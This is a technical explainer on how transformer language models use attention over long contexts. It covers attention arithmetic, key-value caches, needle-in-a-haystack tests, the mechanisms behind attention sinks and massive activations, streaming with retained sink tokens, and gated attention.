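# Attention in long-context language models: sinks, rotary position encoding, retrieval heads and induction heads

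## How a language model reads its context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which one operation, attention, carries information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Explaining how a model uses a long document therefore mostly means explaining what attention does over long distances.

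Researchers explain how a language model reads its context using a few concepts, all of which describe the attention computation. Some concern tokens that attract attention regardless of their content, some concern how the model encodes position, and others concern the parts of the network that retrieve a fact or continue a repeated pattern. Much of the evidence comes from prompts of a few thousand tokens or fewer, and it is unclear how far it applies to prompts of a million tokens.

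### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of long words. Google's Gemini guide *Understand and count tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words.

The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the network add to it one after another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the arithmetic for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, whose design strongly influenced later open models. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward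 block transforms the vector at each position separately. Either way, the block works on a rescaled copy of the running vector and adds its output to the original:

new vector = old vector + block(rescaled old vector)

The rescaling gives every vector the same length, so a block responds to a vector's direction and hardly at all to its size. Each block adds to the stream without overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, shows that the vector at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote. Researchers can therefore credit part of an output to a single component. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

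Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so any information about token 12 in the vector at position 900,000 must have come through attention, in one or more steps.

### One attention head in numbers

An attention block consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head has three learned matrices and multiplies the rescaled vector at every position by each of them, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one decides how much of the earlier position's value the head takes. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

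softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains the product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps these products from growing as vectors get longer, and the result is the attention score. The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

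Before the softmax, the model adds a causal mask to the attention scores, which is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones. Because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, each position gives zero weight to the tokens after it. Llama also rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, which makes the scores depend on the distance between tokens.

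An invented head with d = 4 processes the four tokens "The", "old", "dog" and "barked". Its query at "barked", the last position, is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score (÷ 2) | e to the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| old | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
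| barked | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is the weighted sum of the values, (0.10, 0.04, 0.80, 0.86). It is mostly the value of "dog", with small contributions from the other tokens. At "old", the second position, the same head could have attended only to "The" and "old".

The softmax is sensitive to changes in score. If the score of "dog" drops from 3 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, its weight falls from 0.76 to 0.53. The weights also sum to one even when no key matches the query, so a head always attends to some tokens.

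### Where a head reads and what it writes

The output of the head is shorter than the residual stream, so a fourth matrix, W_O, maps it back to full size before the model adds it in. Call the matrices for queries, keys and values W_Q, W_K and W_V, and let x be the rescaled vector at a position. Leaving position encoding aside, the score between the current position t and an earlier position j is

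x_t W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

and what the head writes from position j is its attention weight on j times

x_j W_V W_O

The first expression, the head's QK circuit, involves only the query and key matrices and determines where the head reads. The second, the OV circuit, determines what it then writes.

The two circuits share no parameters, so heads with identical attention weights can do very different things. Suppose a second head has the same queries and keys as the one in the table, but its value matrix maps "dog" to (0, 0, 0, 0). It still puts three quarters of its attention on "dog", but "dog" adds nothing to its output, which is (0.10, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10).

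Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, base a measurement on this split. They take what a head writes from one position and compute how much it raises the logit of the correct answer. In their illustration, two heads both read from "Eiffel Tower" in a text where the correct answer is a person's name, "Yuki". Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on the phrase and adds roughly nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds 1.3, or about 16 logit points per unit of attention weight. A ranking by attention weight would pick head A. The measurement counts only the direct path from a head to the output, so it can miss a head whose output a later layer turns into the answer. Gema and colleagues suggest that the direct-path assumption is more accurate for heads in late layers.

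### Many heads and the key-value cache

The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each new token every head uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The causal mask prevents later text from changing those keys and values, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 two-byte numbers each, every token adds about half a megabyte to the cache, so a million tokens take up 524 gigabytes. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values. With four heads to a group, the same million tokens take up 131 gigabytes. Heads in a group still have their own queries and their own part of W_O, so they can attend to different tokens and produce different outputs.

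The open models DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 save memory by compressing keys and values into a shorter vector. Computation also grows with context length. With full attention over a million tokens, each head computes about 500 billion scores. Several recent designs therefore mix full attention with compressed, sparse or linear attention.

Most personal computers lack the memory to process long contexts. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, on his blog, that a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 needs at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory to process a million tokens. The parameters, at two bytes each, take up only about 14 gigabytes of that.

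### Context windows in late 2026

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, and among the leading public models it has settled at around one million. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. For Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's frontier models, a table by the outside site AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576. This is consistent with the "up to 1M" that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives for that earlier model.

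This is a fivefold rise in three years. Willison lists context windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude 2.1 in late 2023 and a million, in limited preview, for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. The largest on his page is the ten million Meta claimed for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

Open-weight models tend to have smaller context windows, but they matter for research because outsiders can read or alter a model's attention only if they have its parameters. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, has a context length of 262,144 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*.

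A context window limits how much input a model can take. It may exceed the training length, the longest sequence the model saw in training, and accuracy may vary across it. The Qwen team warned that in some software the accuracy of its million-token models might degrade beyond 262,144 tokens. The size of the window can also depend on the product. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million tokens in ordinary chat but 500,000 in Cowork, another Anthropic product. When a chat nears its limit, the software can replace earlier messages with a summary, after which the model can attend to the summary but not to the original messages.

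### Three kinds of evidence about heads

The easiest way to study a head is to run a prompt and record its attention weights, but people tend to read too much into them. The weights show where a head read but not what it wrote, as heads A and B illustrate. In the middle layers, the vector at "dog" contains more than the word itself, because earlier heads have already added information from other tokens. A head with a weight of 0.76 on that position may be reading that information instead of the word. Researchers were already arguing in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, as Barez and colleagues recount.

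Ablation goes further by disabling a component, either setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts, to see what the model loses. The average is usually safer, because later layers may never have received a zero in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Gema and colleagues replace the query in each head they select with that head's average query over 50 trials, so the head still reads and writes, but where it reads no longer depends on the current token.

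Researchers ablated 50 heads they had identified as important for retrieval in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A score measuring overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they ablated randomly chosen heads instead, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. This comparison matters because any model breaks if enough of it is disabled. They also checked that the model could still recall well-known facts and do simple sums.

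A well-controlled ablation shows that the model in its current form depends on a component for a task, but not what the component computes. A null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component, because other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

Activation patching tests what information a component carries. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a text about Yuki and the same text about Omar, and saves the internal vectors from the first run. The experimenter then reruns the second prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the first run. If the answer shifts from "Omar" towards "Yuki", that head carries information about which name the text contained. This makes patching more specific than ablation, but it detects only what differs between the two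 prompts. If a head is necessary but does the same thing in both runs, patching it will show no effect.

A mechanism that passes such tests may still be one of several behind a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. A circuit found in a prompt of two thousand tokens therefore has to be tested again at a million. Barez and colleagues also say that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while much of what people want from a long context is an answer many tokens long.

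### The needle test and NoLiMa

Researchers mostly use some version of the needle test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, to measure whether a model can use distant text at all. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then repeats this with different text lengths and needle positions to map where the model succeeds.

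A model can score poorly even when its attention can reach the needle. Claude 2.1 answered only 27% of questions correctly in a test of this type by Anthropic. When the company ended the prompt with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context", as the start of the model's answer, the score rose to 98%, as Willison reported at the time. The network and the needle were the same in both cases, so the model could also have reached the information without the added words.

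A good score on the original test can overstate a model's ability to find information in its context, because the question usually repeats words from the needle. If the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is where Yuki lives, a model can succeed by matching "Yuki" with "Yuki" and copying what follows. NoLiMa, a harder variant that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this shortcut by using questions that share no words with the passage that answers them. For example, the question might be which character has been to France. The needle doesn't mention France, so the model has to connect the Eiffel Tower with France before it can find the name.

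Both tests use questions about text that is present. For AbsenceBench, which Willison described in June 2025, Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode scored 96.0 on sequences of numbers and 40.0 on changes to code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism itself causes the difficulty. They might be right, because in the attention formula a query can match only the keys of tokens that are present, and a missing token has no key.

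Text length also matters in such tests. Gema and colleagues searched for attention heads in NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, at most 0.5% of a million-token window.

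## How attention sinks form

In a trained language model, many heads put a large part of their attention weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They found that a model that discards old tokens to save memory keeps working if it retains the first four. In some models, nearly every head has a sink on short texts.

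### Measuring a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure. For one head and a text of T tokens, they average the weight that token k receives from every position able to attend to it:

α_k = (A_k,k + A_k+1,k + … + A_T,k) / (T − k + 1)

Here A_i,k is the weight that position i gives to token k. A head has a sink at token k if α_k is above 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that have a sink there. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to pick the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and makes the result less sensitive to text length.

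The score for the first token still depends on the text's length, which is fixed at 64 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position gives the first token a score of 0.07 in a 64-token text, well under the threshold. In an eight-token text, the same head would score 0.34 and count as having a sink.

By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink at the first token, compared with 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. The figure for Llama 3 8B is still 91% with random tokens instead of natural text. A sink keeps its weight when the words change, unlike a token that is important for its content. For example, a head that attends to animal words will stop attending to the position of "dog" if a word that isn't an animal replaces it. A sink also contributes little to the head's output. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector is much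 shorter than those of other tokens, so a head can put most of its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

A sink is a pattern in the attention weights, whereas a massive activation is a very large value in the residual stream, although the same tokens often have both. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. In Llama 2 7B they found values as large as 2,622 against a median of 0.2, always in the same two of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, or channels. Some recent models don't meet this definition. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of 132 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, only about 180 times the median.

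### From the first token to a nearly constant key

Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the chain of causes that makes the two coincide so often in trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

It starts with the causal mask. The first token has nothing before it, so every head gives it a weight of exactly one on itself, and the queries and keys drop out of the calculation. At the first position the attention block therefore adds

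x₁(W_V¹W_O¹ + W_V²W_O² + …)

with one term per head. The matrix in brackets is the same for every prompt, so attention has become a fixed linear map. Later tokens receive a mixture of values that changes with the text.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies the result. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer. The block computes two projections of its input, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two together and maps the product back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to zero. Since the block multiplies two projections of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input. For the channels with massive activations, Sun and colleagues derive the approximation

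output in channel k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the rescaled input, s is a fixed direction of length one and λ_k is a constant of unusually large magnitude. With 4,096 channels the rescaled vector has length 64. The squared term is then about 1 for a vector pointing in a random direction and 4,096 for one pointing along s. The fixed linear map steers first tokens towards s. All the affected channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they become large together and in nearly constant proportions.

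Each later block only adds to the residual stream, and in these channels the middle layers add amounts hundreds of times smaller than the values already there. The large values therefore persist until one or more blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

In between, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length before every attention block. Two channels make up nearly all of that length, so the others shrink to almost nothing. The four largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Presumably the larger pair belongs to the first token and the smaller pair to a period or newline, since that is where they found such values. Rescaling each vector to length 64 turns both pairs into 55 and 33, and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to below 0.02. As a result, tokens whose vectors were quite different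 at the start enter the attention block with practically the same vector.

A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key, because the key is that vector times W_K. A sink forms only in heads where most queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. The sink's key is unusually short, but Gu and colleagues found that its high scores in Llama 3 8B come from the small angle between it and the queries. The gap in scores need not be huge. If the sink scores 1 and each of 63 other tokens scores −4, the softmax gives the sink 70% of the weight.

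Sun and colleagues also tested how much the first token's identity matters by placing every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. Between 98.4% (Qwen2.5) and 99.9% (Qwen3) of tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose input embeddings had hardly changed during training.

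Periods and newlines in the middle of a text can reach the same state as the first token. Their initial vectors align with the learned scaling factors in the normalization step, which makes the normalized vectors unusually large and causes heads in the early layers to attend mostly from the delimiter to itself. The delimiter is then in nearly the same situation as a first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it. The affected tokens vary by model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2. In Llama 2 7B they also found them at the first period or newline, and in Mixtral 8x7B they also found them at words such as "and" and "of".

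### Making a sink somewhere else

If the account is right, a token in the middle of a text should become a sink when it can attend only to itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and it became a sink in both. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, did the same at position 16 in five models. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues also gave the first key the rotation of a random later position. This hardly changed the sink in most of the models, so the rotary encoding of the first key can't be the main cause.

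Kiya and colleagues think the important condition is that the token's value stays unmixed with other values. They tested this with texts that repeat a single token, where every value is identical and averaging them changes nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed massive activations even though attention was spread across the text. This also explains why Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of zero in Llama models on such texts. Every token has the sink's key, so attention doesn't concentrate on any one of them.

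Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of what mixing does. Suppose all values have length one and the same cosine α with a shared direction, and are otherwise random. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the attention weights. For the first token the sum of squares is 1, so the output keeps its full length. For a token that attends equally to ten others, with α = 0.5, the expression gives 0.325. The direction agrees with their measurements in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first attention block's output has an average length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at index 64.

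The length of the attention output cannot be the whole signal, though. Li and colleagues found that no sink formed when they lengthened the output at index 10 without otherwise changing it, but a sink did form when they amplified only its deviation from the average output. These results fit better with a feed-forward block that responds to a particular direction.

Researchers disagree about exactly how that block responds. The derivation by Sun and colleagues assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models and found that this assumption roughly holds in only one. They argue that a single input channel triggers the amplification. In Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one test sequence while every other channel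 stayed below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other channels did not.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Mao and colleagues also derive an output that grows with the square of the input, and a direction s that points almost entirely along one channel would look much like their gating channel. However, their result is evidence against the specific formula as a general description of these models.

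### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, also has attention sinks, but its architecture differs from Llama's. It adds a learned position vector to each token's initial vector instead of rotating queries and keys, and it adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) worked out how these parts contribute to sinks in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*.

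Because the query is x_i W_Q + b_Q, with b_Q the bias, the score between positions i and j contains the term

b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

which doesn't depend on i at all. It raises or lowers the score of token j equally for every query. In most deep layers this term is far larger for the first token than for any other. The reason lies in the first layer, whose feed-forward block turns the position vector for position 1 into a vector with very large values in channels 138, 378 and 447. These are also channels to which the query bias, passed through the key matrix, is especially sensitive.

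Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention weight on the first token from positions in the second half of each passage, in all layers except the first three and the last.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
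| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw position vectors after the first feed-forward block | 0.557 | 99% |
| Zero the first token's own initial vector | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Zero the key matrix at the three large channels | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key matrix at three random channels | 0.563 | 100% |

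The controls make this account convincing. Removing the token's position almost eliminates the sink, but removing its identity has no effect. The two swaps show that later layers use the processed signal rather than the raw one. However, much of the sink survives some of these changes, including the loss of the query bias, so the circuit does not fully explain the sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

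Attention sinks can form without a query bias, without position encoding, or without feed-forward blocks. Llama has sinks but no query bias. When Gu and colleagues trained small models without any position encoding, 20% of heads had sinks, compared with 18% in models with rotary encoding. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks in a model with more attention, its sink ratio rose.

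### One phenomenon, several mechanisms

Sinks are therefore common, but the mechanism behind them varies, and an intervention that removes them from one model may do nothing in another. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested one such intervention in three models, holding the three channels with the largest activations at zero or at their median throughout the network. The average weight on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B, but it barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia 410M (0.640 to 0.713). The test used only eight sequences, and the intervention badly damaged prediction in all three models, but the difference between Llama 3 8B and the other two is very large.

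The GPT-2 result is puzzling because Li's three channels, 138, 378 and 447, are the same ones that Ran-Milo and colleagues identified. Zeroing the key matrix at those channels reduced the sink's weight by a third, yet suppressing the channels themselves did not reduce it. The normalization step could explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. Without the huge values, rescaling makes all the other channels of the first token larger, and these may carry enough of the position signal to maintain the sink. If only the key matrix changes, the huge values still account for most of the vector's length and the other channels stay small.

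Mistral 7B's sink evidently depends on the special start token that normally precedes the text, and hardly at all on a token being first. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token, Mistral's sink ratio dropped from 87% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B also normally receives a start token, but removing it lowered the sink ratio only from 94% to 89%, with the whole drop in the first two layers. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence to training with sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, so the start token is soon out of range.

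Training data can also change where a sink forms. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed there instead of at the first token. The causal mask makes the first token easy to single out, but a model learns to use that token as a sink only during training. In their small models, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps.

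### Separating sinks from massive activations

In the trained Llama models, massive activations lead to sinks. To test whether sinks require them, Sun and colleagues trained 7B Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens in the standard setup, and changed one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which any token in the first half of the text passes the 0.3 threshold. The baseline ratio was 46.0%, far below the 92% that Gu and colleagues measured in the released Llama 2 7B. Much of that gap probably comes from shorter training, since doubling the training data raised the ratio to 63.3%.

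| Design | Sink ratio | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: normalize each block's input | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Output normalization with query-key normalization | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replace normalization with a bounded function | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Normalizing a block's output limits how much any one block can add to the residual stream, which cuts the peak activation by a factor of seven but barely changes the sink ratio. That peak of 520 may still qualify as massive. The model with a peak of 92 is stronger evidence that sinks can form without massive activations, because none of its values reach the threshold of 100 and 42% of its heads still have sinks. The bounded function, DynamicTanh, acts on each channel separately,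 so it can't shrink the other channels when one is huge. That model still uses the first token as its sink, but Sun and colleagues did not determine how.

Larger activations don't necessarily mean more sinks. Turning off weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, raised the peak activation to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

The sink ratio rose with the dimension of each head (the length of its queries and keys). With 32 heads per layer, increasing the dimension from 8 to 128 raised the ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. But smaller heads also reduce the model's total attention capacity, and the model with 8-dimensional heads predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 11.3. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second series in which the number of heads times their dimension stayed fixed. The ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 46.0% with 32 heads of dimension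 128 and 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256, so capacity alone doesn't explain the effect. They suggest that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from all the others and still distinguish ordinary tokens from one another.

Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between zero and one without requiring the weights to sum to one. In a model with one billion parameters, the sink ratio fell from 45% to 2% and the massive activations disappeared. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one again, in a smaller model, 30% of heads had sinks. Sun and colleagues also nearly eliminated sinks while keeping the softmax, by adding a gate that lets each head scale down its output.

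## What attention sinks are for

Language models can do without attention sinks, since Sun and colleagues' gated models predict text as well as ordinary ones. But ordinary training produces sinks in nearly every transformer language model, and a model that has learned to use them can fail completely without them. Researchers have proposed four overlapping explanations for why heads learn to use a sink, and each predicts different results from changing the attention formula or the training.

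### Four proposed purposes

According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a sink absorbs the attention weight that a head's softmax must assign even when no key matches the query. The first token is easy to learn as a sink because every later position can attend to it. If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when the weights no longer have to sum to one. The sigmoid experiment by Gu and colleagues fits that prediction.

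Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a deep network from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer adds an average of other positions' values to each vector. After many layers the vectors can become so alike that the model loses the differences between tokens. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token i can alter the final vector at position j. Leaving the residual connection aside, it is

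C^L × (sum over all routes from i to j of the product of the attention weights along the route)

where L is the number of layers, C is a constant and a route picks one position in each layer. Suppose there is one head per layer and it puts 80% of its weight on the sink. A step between two ordinary tokens then has a weight of at most 0.2, and a route with two such steps contributes at most 0.04. No route from a later token can pass through the sink, because the first token attends only to itself.

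More layers and longer texts add routes, so this account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained. They find strong sinks in 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, but Gu and colleagues report 99% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B, so figures from different papers don't show a consistent trend with size.

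They also tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the network. The change spread much further when they removed the start token that serves as the sink. This fits the account, but Gemma normally receives a start token, so removing it may disturb the model in other ways too.

A head in Gemma's first layer shows how a sink limits mixing. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value vector has the smallest norm in the text, so the head's output is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues recognise this as a natural example of a synthetic task that Guo and colleagues analysed in 2024, in which a model must copy an earlier token after certain triggers and can otherwise ignore the context.

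Sun and colleagues describe the sink as an implicit gate, and a little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let s be the sink's score, let Z be the sum of e to the score over all other tokens, and suppose the sink's value is zero. The head's output is then what it would have been without the sink, multiplied by

Z / (e^s + Z) = σ(ln Z − s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function. If the sink scores 1 and 63 other tokens score −4, the factor is 0.30. Both Z and s depend on the current query, so the head can write at full strength at one position and almost nothing at the next. If sinks exist to do this, an explicit gate should replace them, provided that it also depends on the input.

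The last proposal is that sinks help some heads attend locally. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they suggest that the sink lets these heads avoid attending to distant text when it isn't useful. If so, models trained only to make predictions late in long texts should have fewer sinks. However, the formula above shows that a sink scales down the weights on near and distant tokens by the same factor, so a head's preference for near tokens has to come from their scores. The sink can still stop the head from spreading its weight over distant text when nothing nearby matches.

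### Streaming with a few retained tokens

The streaming experiment shows how much a trained model depends on its sinks. A chat program that runs for days cannot store the keys and values of every token, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. When Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping the latest 1,024, perplexity was 5,158, far too high for the model's predictions to be useful. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines raised it only to 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly matters.

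The damage varied widely between models. The table gives each model's perplexity with a fixed cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others.

| First tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT 7B | Falcon 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 460 | 17.9 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

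The softmax explains the collapse. In most layers of Llama 2 7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often puts more than half of its attention on the first token. If a sink with a weight of 0.8 leaves the cache, the softmax multiplies every other weight by five. Because the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about five times as large. Heads that had added almost nothing now all produce full-sized outputs at the same time.

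A slower method supports this reading. For each new token, the software can discard the cache and reprocess only the latest stretch of text. This gives nearly the same perplexity as keeping the first four tokens, probably because the first token of the reprocessed text can attend only to itself and becomes a new sink. With an ordinary sliding cache, the oldest remaining token can't replace the lost sinks, because the model computed its key and value while earlier tokens were still present. Keeping the original sinks avoids the recomputation, and generation was up to 22.2 times faster than with this method.

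The method also renumbers positions. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 while the model generates token 9, the software numbers these eight tokens 0 to 7. Distances between tokens then never exceed the size of the cache, however long the text grows, so the model never has to handle a distance it didn't see in training. With this arrangement, perplexity stayed stable over four million tokens in models from all four families.

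Attention sinks keep generation stable, but they don't preserve information from text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues gave a version of Llama 2 7B a stream of facts and asked about facts a set distance back. With the first four tokens and the 2,044 most recent ones in the cache, accuracy was 75% when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and zero when it lay 2,300 back. With 16,380 recent tokens, accuracy was 29% at 13,800 tokens back and zero at 18,400. The recent tokens could have carried over some information from the discarded text, since the model processed them while older text was still in the cache, but nothing usable survived in this test. The sinks can't carry any, because the model computed their keys and values before the rest of the text arrived.

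The experiment shows that heads in a trained model depend on the sink's share of the weight, as all four proposals predict. Some diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps with attention in both directions, depend on sinks much less. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) found that sinks in these models often move between steps. Blocking the strongest sink lowered three such models' scores on school mathematics problems by at most three points, whereas Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85% to 2%. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured far more sink movement in diffusion models than in ordinary ones.

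### Replacing the sink with a gate

To find out why sinks form, researchers have to change how models are built and train them again. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate before the matrix W_O maps it back to the residual stream:

gated output = output ⊙ σ(xW_G)

Here x is the rescaled vector at the current position, W_G is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors channel by channel. A simpler version computes one number per head. In a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, the per-channel gate cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the per-head gate cut it to 7.3%.

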